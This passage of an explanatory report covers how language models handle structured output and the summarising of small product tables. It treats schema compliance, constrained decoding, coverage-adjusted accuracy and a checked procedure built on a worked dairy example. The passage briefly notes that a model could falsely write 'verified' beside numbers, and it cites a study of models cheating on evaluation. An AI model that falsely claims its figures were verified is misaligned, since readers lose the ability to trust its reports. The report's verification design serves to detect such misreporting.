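Some of the failures reflect the schema's length limits more than the model's ability. Nine of Sonnet's answers were 417 to 500 characters long, over the limit of 400. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, all 18 of Sonnet's length failures passed.

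Small models can also give correct answers in an unusable format. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters school mathematics problems and a short instruction to answer in JSON. They counted an answer only if it was correct and valid JSON. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.3% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4%. Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4% of the problems but scored zero because it put every answer in a code fence. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored zero for the same reason.

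A revised prompt that told Gemma not to use fences raised its score to about 80% on a validation set. But Haiku used fences even though Verma's prompt told it not to, so this instruction does not work for every model. Galeone and colleagues work for the company that developed the prompt-rewriting tool they recommend, but the fence problem is easy to verify.

Models also produce invalid output more often with complicated schemas in everyday use. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) covers about nine million uses of a tool that extracts data from web pages, and reports that 93% of the responses were valid. In the smaller released set, mostly from GPT-4o-mini, validity fell from 98% to 20% when schemas had seven or more levels of nesting. A schema for a list of findings about eight sauces needs only two or three levels.

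### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents many of these failures by controlling which tokens the model can write:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability, as usual.
2. Software works out which tokens would keep the output valid and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
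4. It chooses a token, adds it to the output and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Suppose a schema for the sauce table has a field called "direction" and each possible value is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Unconstrained | Schema allows three values | Schema allows two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| falling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
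| cannot tell | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With three permitted values, the software divides each value's probability by their total, 0.80. This makes "cannot tell", the correct answer for a snapshot table, more likely, but it also makes "rising" more likely. If the schema leaves out "cannot tell", the model has to report a trend that the table cannot support, and the output will still match the schema.

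Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the method cannot make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema permits that answer. At each step, the method divides the answer's probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens, which never exceeds 1. The proof does not apply to the two-value schema because that schema excludes the correct answer.

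Constrained decoding does not guarantee a complete answer, because the model may reach its length limit before it closes the last bracket. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) recommends reporting these truncated answers separately from wrong ones. In 300 paired tests of a DeepSeek model on mathematics, five answers were cut off at a limit of 2,048 tokens and none at 8,192.

The method also cannot enforce some rules. For example, a JSON schema cannot require a field called "number of findings" to match the length of the list, so a program has to check this afterwards. Verma points out that support for other rules varies between products.

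### Valid fields with wrong values

An answer in the requested format can still contain any false statement that fits the field. For the sauce table, a model could return "fruit sauces" as the subject, "rising" as the direction and "mean rating 3.9" as the evidence. Every field would have the right type and the rating would be correct, but it would not support the trend.

Singh and colleagues compared each field with the correct value. The 16 models that met the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 25% of the values wrong. The paper's text gives this range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% is from GPT-OSS-20B, which met the schema only 85.8% of the time.

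The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American", and to count correct items as wrong if they were in a different order. Outputs that failed the schema scored zero, which accounts for up to about three percentage points of the errors of the models that produced them. Other errors were real mistakes that a format check could not catch. For example, one model gave the age range of a product's target market as "25 to 35" when the people in the meeting had said 15 to 35.

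Enforcing the schema made little difference to whether the values were correct. In a test on 115 meeting transcripts, enforcement raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance from 86.0% to 95.6%, but the share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4's compliance fell from 86.9% to 80.8% with enforcement, so a provider's enforcement setting does not always improve compliance.

Small errors in a valid list can also make the final answer wrong, since one missing or repeated item is enough to change a count. Tan and colleagues asked for statistics such as the number of countries or the median sample size across articles. The lists behind these answers scored 80.3% on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong items, but only 39.0% of the final answers were correct. The models could not run code, which would have fixed arithmetic errors but not errors in the lists.

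### Whether format demands make answers worse

Earlier studies reported that hard format constraints reduced performance by 10% to 30%, according to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). More recent work suggests that most of the loss comes from asking for the format rather than from blocking tokens.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and of constrained decoding separately in six open-weight models. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added. Constrained decoding raised compliance with the format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format.

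Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and requested format were the same. Galeone and colleagues got much worse results with constrained decoding, but their prompts in these tests did not explain the format. Gemma scored only 15.3%, more than half of its outputs were exact duplicates, and the three models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to respond. Lee and colleagues left out constrained decoding with prompts that did not explain the format because it produced incoherent text.

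The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the schema requires. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked for JSON with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. On hard mathematics problems, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers reached the length limit. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model with a mathematics schema that required only the reasoning and the answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and raising the length limit did not remove the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy did not fall on these problems, and no model's accuracy changed significantly on easy ones. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven questions out of 133.

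Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to JSON recovered 80% to 87% of the loss for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues found that a similar two-step method significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened two.

Most of these tests used mathematics or logic, where a model needs room to reason. The test closest to a trend summary is a set of 500 writing tasks in *The Format Tax*. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered Qwen3-32B's quality score from 56.7 to 49.9. The loss remained when the judge saw the text without the markup, but it fell to half a point when the model wrote the text first and formatted it afterwards. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) reports that constrained decoding does the most harm when the prompt is vague or the model is weak at following instructions. Both conditions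 apply when a small model has to answer "What are the trends?" in JSON.

### Reporting coverage beside accuracy

Researchers often leave invalid outputs out of a model's average, which can make an unreliable model look better than a reliable one. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about product tables. The first gives 100 valid answers, 80 of them correct, and the second gives only 50 valid answers, 45 of them correct. If invalid outputs are left out, the second model scores 90% and the first 80%, even though the first answered 35 more questions correctly.

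| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 100 | 40 |
| Correct answers among them | 70 | 32 |
| Accuracy on valid answers | 70% | 80% |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |
| Correct and valid, out of all requests | 70% | 32% |

Coverage, as in the beer festival study, is the share of requests that received a valid answer. Multiplying it by the accuracy on valid answers gives the last row: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. Model B has the higher accuracy when invalid answers are left out, but a user would get fewer than half as many usable correct answers from it. Leaving them out may favor Model B even more if it tends to break the format on hard questions, because the remaining questions are then easier.

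*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) ranks models by their accuracy on valid answers. In its 2026 results, Kimi K2.6 comes first with 70.8%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 54.4%. But Kimi gave valid answers to only 7.9% of the questions, so it answered 5.6% of all questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 gave valid answers to every question. The table lists accuracy on valid answers, the share of questions with valid answers, and accuracy on all questions, and it marks Kimi's low share of valid answers with a warning.

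Counting every invalid answer as wrong mixes errors of formatting with errors of knowledge. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of the values right and GPT-OSS-20B got 69.3%. Dividing each score by the share of the model's outputs that were valid gives roughly 83% and 81% accuracy on valid outputs, so most of the gap came from the format. Similarly, *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, found that some apparent gains in accuracy arose partly because its software could extract answers more easily from shorter outputs.

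When it is unclear what the invalid answers would have been, researchers can calculate the score under more than one assumption. Model B's 60 invalid answers might all have been wrong or all right, so its underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reported its results both with unreadable answers dropped and with them counted as no evidence, and its conclusion held either way. Researchers can also replace each missing answer with a simple default. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of forecasting, used the last observed value in one of its checks. This matters for very small models because, without extra training, Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters gave no readable forecast for 49%, 52% and 80% of requests.

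Error counts for trend summaries should also be reported with coverage, the share of requests that produce a valid summary, and averaged over valid summaries only. If a model makes two unsupported claims per summary but writes a summary for only half of the requests, it averages one unsupported claim per request, which hides the missing summaries.

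## A procedure for using a model on a small production or consumer table

Researchers have separately tested most parts of a procedure for analysing a small product table with a language model, but nobody appears to have tested the complete procedure. The steps below put those parts in order.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and define the terms | Measured on a large retail database |
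| 2. Calculate the figures with code | Measured, including on tables of about five rows |
| 3. Have the model word only those figures | Measured on sleep records and epidemic projections |
| 4. Require rows and a calculation for each claim | Partly measured |
| 5. Put background knowledge under its own heading | Mostly reasoned |
| 6. Rerun with the labels swapped | Measured as a test for prior knowledge, not as a way to improve answers |
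| 7. Have a person check the claims | Mostly reasoned |

As an invented example, a dairy has recorded its yoghurt output in tonnes.

| Line | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 410 | 402 | 405 | 398 | 391 |
| Fruit | 120 | 131 | 128 | 140 | 152 |
| Oat-based | 20 | 24 | 31 | 37 | 45 |

If the dairy pasted this into a chatbot and asked for the trends, it might get the following answer, also invented:

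> Plant-based products drive growth, with oat-based output up 125% since 2021. Fruit yoghurt has grown every year and reached 152 tonnes. Plain yoghurt is still the largest line, at 398 tonnes in 2025. Health concerns drive the shift, and demand for oat-based yoghurt will keep rising.

Both tonnages are in the table, but only three of the eight claims hold up.

### State the question and define the terms

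A request for "the trends" leaves the choice of comparison to the model. The dairy could ask which line added the most tonnes between 2021 and 2025, and whether any line shrank. It should also write down which questions the table can be used to answer. The columns record output by line and year, which is enough to work out changes in output and each line's share. They contain nothing on sales, prices, customers or reasons, so the table can't support the claims about health and demand.

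Some words need a definition too. Oat-based yoghurt grew fastest in percentage terms, but fruit yoghurt added more tonnes, so either could be said to lead growth. Three lines of notes would settle this:

- Output means tonnes produced in a calendar year, not tonnes sold.
- Growth means the change in tonnes from 2021 to 2025, with the percentage given second.
- Plain and fruit yoghurt contain cow's milk, so oat-based is the only plant-based line.

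Companies with large databases call such a set of definitions a semantic layer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, measured the effect of adding one. They asked three models 100 questions about a 25-table retail database, with one attempt per question to write a query. The prompt contained either the database structure alone or the structure plus a short document in which an analyst defined the measures and explained the data's quirks. They scored 99 of the 100 questions.

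| Model | Structure only (%) | With definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 |

The definitions made much more difference than the choice of model. Without the definitions, models often added up daily stock counts over time, which gave totals about a thousand times too large. They also treated "last quarter" as the quarter before today, although the data ended in 2009. The faulty queries ran without an error message, so a user would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

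With the document, about 30% of the answers were still wrong, mostly on questions it did not cover, such as those about percentiles or correlations. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software. The analyst who wrote the document had seen the dataset, though not the final questions. A model can make fewer kinds of mistakes with a dairy's single table, so a document like this would probably help less there.

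Some products enforce the definitions with software instead of leaving the model to apply them. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a benchmark by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which enforcement raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on an insurance database from 84.1% to 100%. When failures did occur with enforced definitions, they were typically refusals, while models that wrote their own queries tended to give wrong numbers confidently.

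### Calculate the figures with code

The best evidence for this step on very small tables comes from *DenTab* (Hamdi, Tamasna and Paquet, 2026), a collection of 2,000 French dental estimates with a median of five rows and 11 columns. Qwen3-VL-32B got 76.8% of column sums right when it read a correct text version of the table and did the addition itself, and 95.9% when it wrote a short program for a calculator to execute. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on longer inputs, where a Qwen model that wrote and ran Python answered all 1,200 aggregation tasks correctly.

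Calculating with code removes the most common kind of error that models make in plain arithmetic. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, most errors were rounding or arithmetic mistakes, and at most 1% of answers were hallucinations or refusals.

But the model still has to write the correct program. With code, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on simple sums in the dental tables rose from 55.2% to 90.2%, but its accuracy on sums with a condition, such as adding only the rows for one treatment, stayed at about 37%. In one example from Hamdi and colleagues, a model included a subtotal row and reported 180 instead of 90. A producer should therefore delete or clearly label total rows before pasting in a table.

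Code also fails on some questions that a model can answer by reading the table directly. In *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering*, a direct-reading model solved 768 questions that the code-based method missed, while the code-based method solved 315 that the direct-reading model missed. Models have even more trouble choosing what to calculate. In *SleuthBench* (2026), six models with a Python tool still had difficulty finding patterns planted in tables of 1,000 rows. This is another reason for the dairy to choose its comparisons in advance.

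For the yoghurt table, the calculations give seven facts.

| | Fact | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Total output rose by 38 tonnes (6.9%) | 588 − 550 |
| B | Fruit rose by 32 tonnes (26.7%) | 152 − 120 |
| C | Oat-based rose by 25 tonnes (125%) | 45 − 20 |
| D | Plain fell by 19 tonnes (4.6%) | 391 − 410 |
| E | Oat-based rose every year, but fruit fell in 2023 | Differences between neighbouring years |
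| F | Plain made up 66.5% of output in 2025 | 391 ÷ 588 |
| G | Trend p-values are 0.083 for plain, 0.083 for fruit and 0.017 for oat-based | Exact Mann–Kendall test |

The p-values in fact G come from the test of rising and falling order described earlier. Because the dairy is testing three lines, it should multiply each p-value by three (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. Even the result for the unbroken rise in oat-based output therefore equals the usual threshold of 0.05 rather than falling below it. If the dairy had decided before seeing any figures to test only the oat-based line, it could use the uncorrected 0.017.

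### Have the model word only those figures

The model now gets the list of facts instead of the table, so that it has no reason to make comparisons of its own. An instruction for the dairy might read:

> Summarise these facts in up to 120 words for the production manager. Report the change in every line, largest first, including any that fell. Put the letter of the supporting fact after each claim. Do not add causes or forecasts. If the facts do not answer the question, write that they do not.

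In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) tested this division of labour on 280 nights of sleep records from 20 people. Code compared each night with the person's average, chose the measure to report, and checked which possible causes, such as alcohol, the person had logged. A model then wrote a short message. Cheng and colleagues also gave the model individual jobs to see what went wrong. The table gives averages over six models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

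| Division of labour | Wrong or unsupported numbers (%) | Messages with an unsupported cause (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code analyses, the model only writes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The model also makes the comparisons | 16.9 | 7.3 |
| The model also decides which causes have support | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| The model also prepares the list of facts for the writing step | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| The model does everything in one prompt, with examples | 23.8 | 2.0 |

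The model made far more numerical errors when it did the comparisons itself. Even reorganising correct facts before the writing step introduced errors, so the dairy should paste in the calculated list unchanged. A larger model would not necessarily solve the problem. When the models decided which causes had support, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of unsupported causes, at 43.6%.

When the model also chose which measure to report, its choice broke the selection rule 65.8% of the time, although the prompt stated the rule. The rule came from Eight Sleep, which employs Cheng and colleagues and whose system they tested. It was not a medical standard, so a choice that broke it was not necessarily a bad one. The study measured how well models followed the system's rules, not whether the messages helped anyone. Still, a dairy that wants to hear about every line, including those that shrank, should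 not leave the selection to the model.

*EpiNarrate* adds rules about which figures belong together. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) built it to describe COVID-19 projections under different assumptions about vaccination and the virus. Its simplest rule allows a comparison between two scenarios only if they differ in exactly one respect. In the yoghurt table, the same rule would allow comparing oat-based output in 2021 with oat-based output in 2025, or oat-based output with fruit output in 2025, but not oat-based output in 2025 with fruit output in 2021.

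On three sets of projections, 89% to 100% of the numerical claims in *EpiNarrate*'s reports passed a check against the data. GPT-5.5, working directly from a sample of the data, scored 88% to 100% but made fewer numerical claims. The checker was also a language model, and it sometimes rejected correct figures because it could not follow the arithmetic. *EpiNarrate* covered more of the findings in the experts' summaries, scoring 44% to 78% compared with 28% to 40% for GPT-5.5. Part of that advantage may come from *EpiNarrate* having all the data rather than a sample. Still, it ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, so good preparation can apparently make up for a weaker model.

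A system can calculate every fact by rule and still prompt its model to report too many findings. In *MIND*, a dashboard for mental health clinicians by Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), a model first judges which questions the patient's data can answer. For those questions, the system detects trends with tests that include Mann–Kendall and puts the results into fixed sentences, which a model then combines and rewords. If no result is significant, the system still instructs the model to write an insight, and a separate exploratory step has to produce at least 15. The dairy's instruction should instead allow the model to report no findings.

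In a trial, 16 clinicians rated *MIND* higher than a plainer dashboard for revealing hidden insights (5.75 versus 3.93 out of 7), but about the same for trustworthiness (5.93 versus 5.87). Both dashboards used the same calculated facts, so the trial did not test whether calculating facts by rule makes a summary more accurate.

For open-ended exploration, a producer can let the model suggest findings first and then check them with calculations. In *NotebookRAG* (Shan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model describes charts and statistical code then corrects the descriptions. In a study with 24 participants, users rated the system higher than ChatGPT's data analysis tool on most measures. However, ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, and if the model searches until something stands out, the finding may be a coincidence even when the calculations are correct. The dairy should treat these findings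 as questions to test against next year's figures.

### Require rows and a calculation for each claim

Each claim in the summary should come with the cells and calculation behind it. For the 125% rise, the cells are the oat-based figures for 2021 and 2025, and the calculation is (45 − 20) ÷ 20. A reader can then spot a wrong year or product line, which searching for the number would not reveal.

Writing out the calculation may also help the model. In a test on a single report, Datta and colleagues removed the step-by-step reasoning that *EpiNarrate*'s model used to derive its figures, and the share of claims that passed the check fell from 100% (of 30 claims) to 70% (of 46).

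*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to automate part of the check. The model has to link each number to a stored record, such as "oat-based output, 2025, 45 tonnes". A separate program compares the number with the record under a stated rule, such as an exact match or a match after rounding to one decimal place, and displays a mark beside the number if it passes. Because the program adds the mark, the model cannot fake it by writing "verified".

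Solatorio proves that a number without a matching record cannot receive the mark, but the guarantee covers only the numbers. "Fruit output reached 45 tonnes" could still pass if the model attached the 45 to the oat-based record, although a reader who opened the record would see the mistake. The check also does not cover the reasoning around a number or any statement without numbers.

Someone should look at a number that fails an automatic check before deleting it, because it may still be right. Many of the numbers that failed in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues were correct.

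### Put background knowledge under its own heading

If the dairy wants to know why oat-based output rose, a model may suggest useful explanations, such as health concerns, lactose intolerance or a new supermarket contract. These belong under a heading such as "Background, not from the table", with a note on what data would test each one, so that the manager can use them without mistaking them for findings.

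This step is based mainly on the reasoning about stated priors in an earlier section. No study appears to have compared summaries with and without a separate heading, or tested whether readers keep the two kinds of claim apart. The sleep study gives some indirect support. Unsupported causes were rare when code controlled which causes the message could mention, and also when one prompt combined clear rules with examples (2.0%). A well-written instruction may be enough to keep guesses about causes out of the main summary, though that prompt did little to prevent wrong numbers.

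### Rerun with the labels swapped

The dairy can use the same kind of swap described earlier for the sauce table. The rule in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) is to give every category another category's name. The dairy could give the plain figures to "oat-based", the fruit figures to "plain" and the oat-based figures to "fruit". The list of facts needs the same change, because a model that isn't given the table can still react to the words "oat-based".

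A correct summary of the swapped version would report that plain yoghurt added the most tonnes, fruit grew fastest and oat-based output fell by 19 tonnes. If the model still writes that plant-based products drive growth, it based that claim on the product's name and not on the figures.

The sizes of the figures can also reveal which product line is which, since plain yoghurt is often a dairy's largest product. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tests for this by multiplying each column by its own undisclosed factor. The dairy should instead multiply the whole table by one factor, so that comparisons between lines stay valid.

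*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) measured the effect of names by replacing them with codes. Claude had to choose the 20 best drug targets from 100 genes, using only the data supplied. On average, 16% of its choices changed when it could not see the names. It ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first when it saw the name but fifth when it saw only a code, and its reason for the higher rank included a fact about existing drugs that was not in the data. When a model picked 20 undervalued companies from about 500, 30% to 40% of the choices changed.

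The effect was larger where the data were less clear. The share of choices that changed was 10% for the cancer with the strongest signals and 25% for the one with the weakest. A table with five yearly figures per line also gives weak signals, so names could matter a good deal there, although nobody has measured this. Cuccarese does not claim that answers without names are better, and the answers with and without names included the same number of already approved drug targets.

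The dairy should also read each changed answer before calling it an error. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests that altered a model's input and compared the outputs. The researchers read 937 of the cases their software had flagged and found that about 62% were real faults. Others were harmless differences in wording or came from an alteration that had changed the meaning. The dairy should also run the original version twice for comparison.

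### Have a person check the claims

Business users in an earlier trial overlooked serious flaws in a model's analysis even after a warning, so a general instruction to be careful is not enough. Splitting the summary into single claims and looking up each one should help. The check would go as follows for the summary at the start of this section.

| Claim | What the table contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
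| Plant-based products drive growth | Oat-based added 25 tonnes, fruit 32 | Contradicted |
| Oat-based output is up 125% | 20 in 2021, 45 in 2025 | Data-supported |
| Fruit has grown every year | 131 in 2022, 128 in 2023 | Contradicted |
| Fruit reached 152 tonnes | 152 in 2025 | Data-supported |
| Plain is the largest line | 391 of 588 tonnes in 2025 | Data-supported |
| Plain output was 398 tonnes in 2025 | 398 in 2024, 391 in 2025 | Contradicted |
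| Health concerns drive the shift | Nothing on health or motives | Generic, cannot be checked |
| Demand for oat-based will keep rising | Output only, and nothing after 2025 | Generic, cannot be checked |

The first verdict depends on defining growth as tonnes added. Without that definition, someone could defend the claim by citing the 125% figure, so the definition has to come before the summary.

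The checker should start with the claims that have no matching cells, because the users in that trial were worse at noticing missing information than incorrect statements. If possible, the checker should be someone who knows the business. A production manager, for example, may know that the dairy bought a second oat line in 2023, which would explain the rise better than anything in the table. We don't know how many errors a claim-by-claim check catches.

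A corrected summary, with letters that refer to the list of facts, could read:

> Total output rose by 38 tonnes between 2021 and 2025 (A). Fruit yoghurt added the most, 32 tonnes, despite a dip in 2023 (B, E). Oat-based yoghurt added 25 tonnes and grew fastest in percentage terms, by 125% (C). Plain yoghurt fell by 19 tonnes but still made up about two-thirds of output (D, F). With only five years of figures and three lines tested, there is only weak evidence that any of these changes is a lasting trend (G). Interest in health may have helped oat-based yoghurt, but this suggestion doesn't come from the table, and testing it would require sales figures and a customer survey.

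### When a spreadsheet is enough

The dairy doesn't need a language model for any of the figures in its summary. Facts A to F take only addition, subtraction and division, and the p-values come from the short count of possible orders shown earlier. With three product lines and five years, a person can enter the formulas in a few minutes and see which cells each formula uses. A line chart would also show that fruit output dipped in 2023 and that plain output is much larger than the rest.

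A spreadsheet is therefore the better choice when the table is clean, the question is fixed and the reader mainly wants the numbers. It can also write simple sentences. *MIND* uses fixed sentences with gaps for the name, direction and dates, and a spreadsheet formula can produce "Oat-based output rose from 20 to 45 tonnes" in the same way. If the dairy needs the same report every month, it can reuse the formulas without checking new wording each time.

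A model can still help set this up. Cheng and colleagues suggest using AI agents to help people build and audit such a system before anyone relies on it. The dairy could ask a chatbot for the formulas, test them on a year it has already worked out by hand, and then use the spreadsheet from then on.

A model is more useful when the material includes text, such as tasters' comments, or when the summary has to suit different readers. It can also help clean up inconsistent product names before the calculation, as long as someone compares row counts and totals before and after the cleanup. For a single summary of fifteen numbers, checking the model's claims will probably take longer than writing the four or five sentences by hand.
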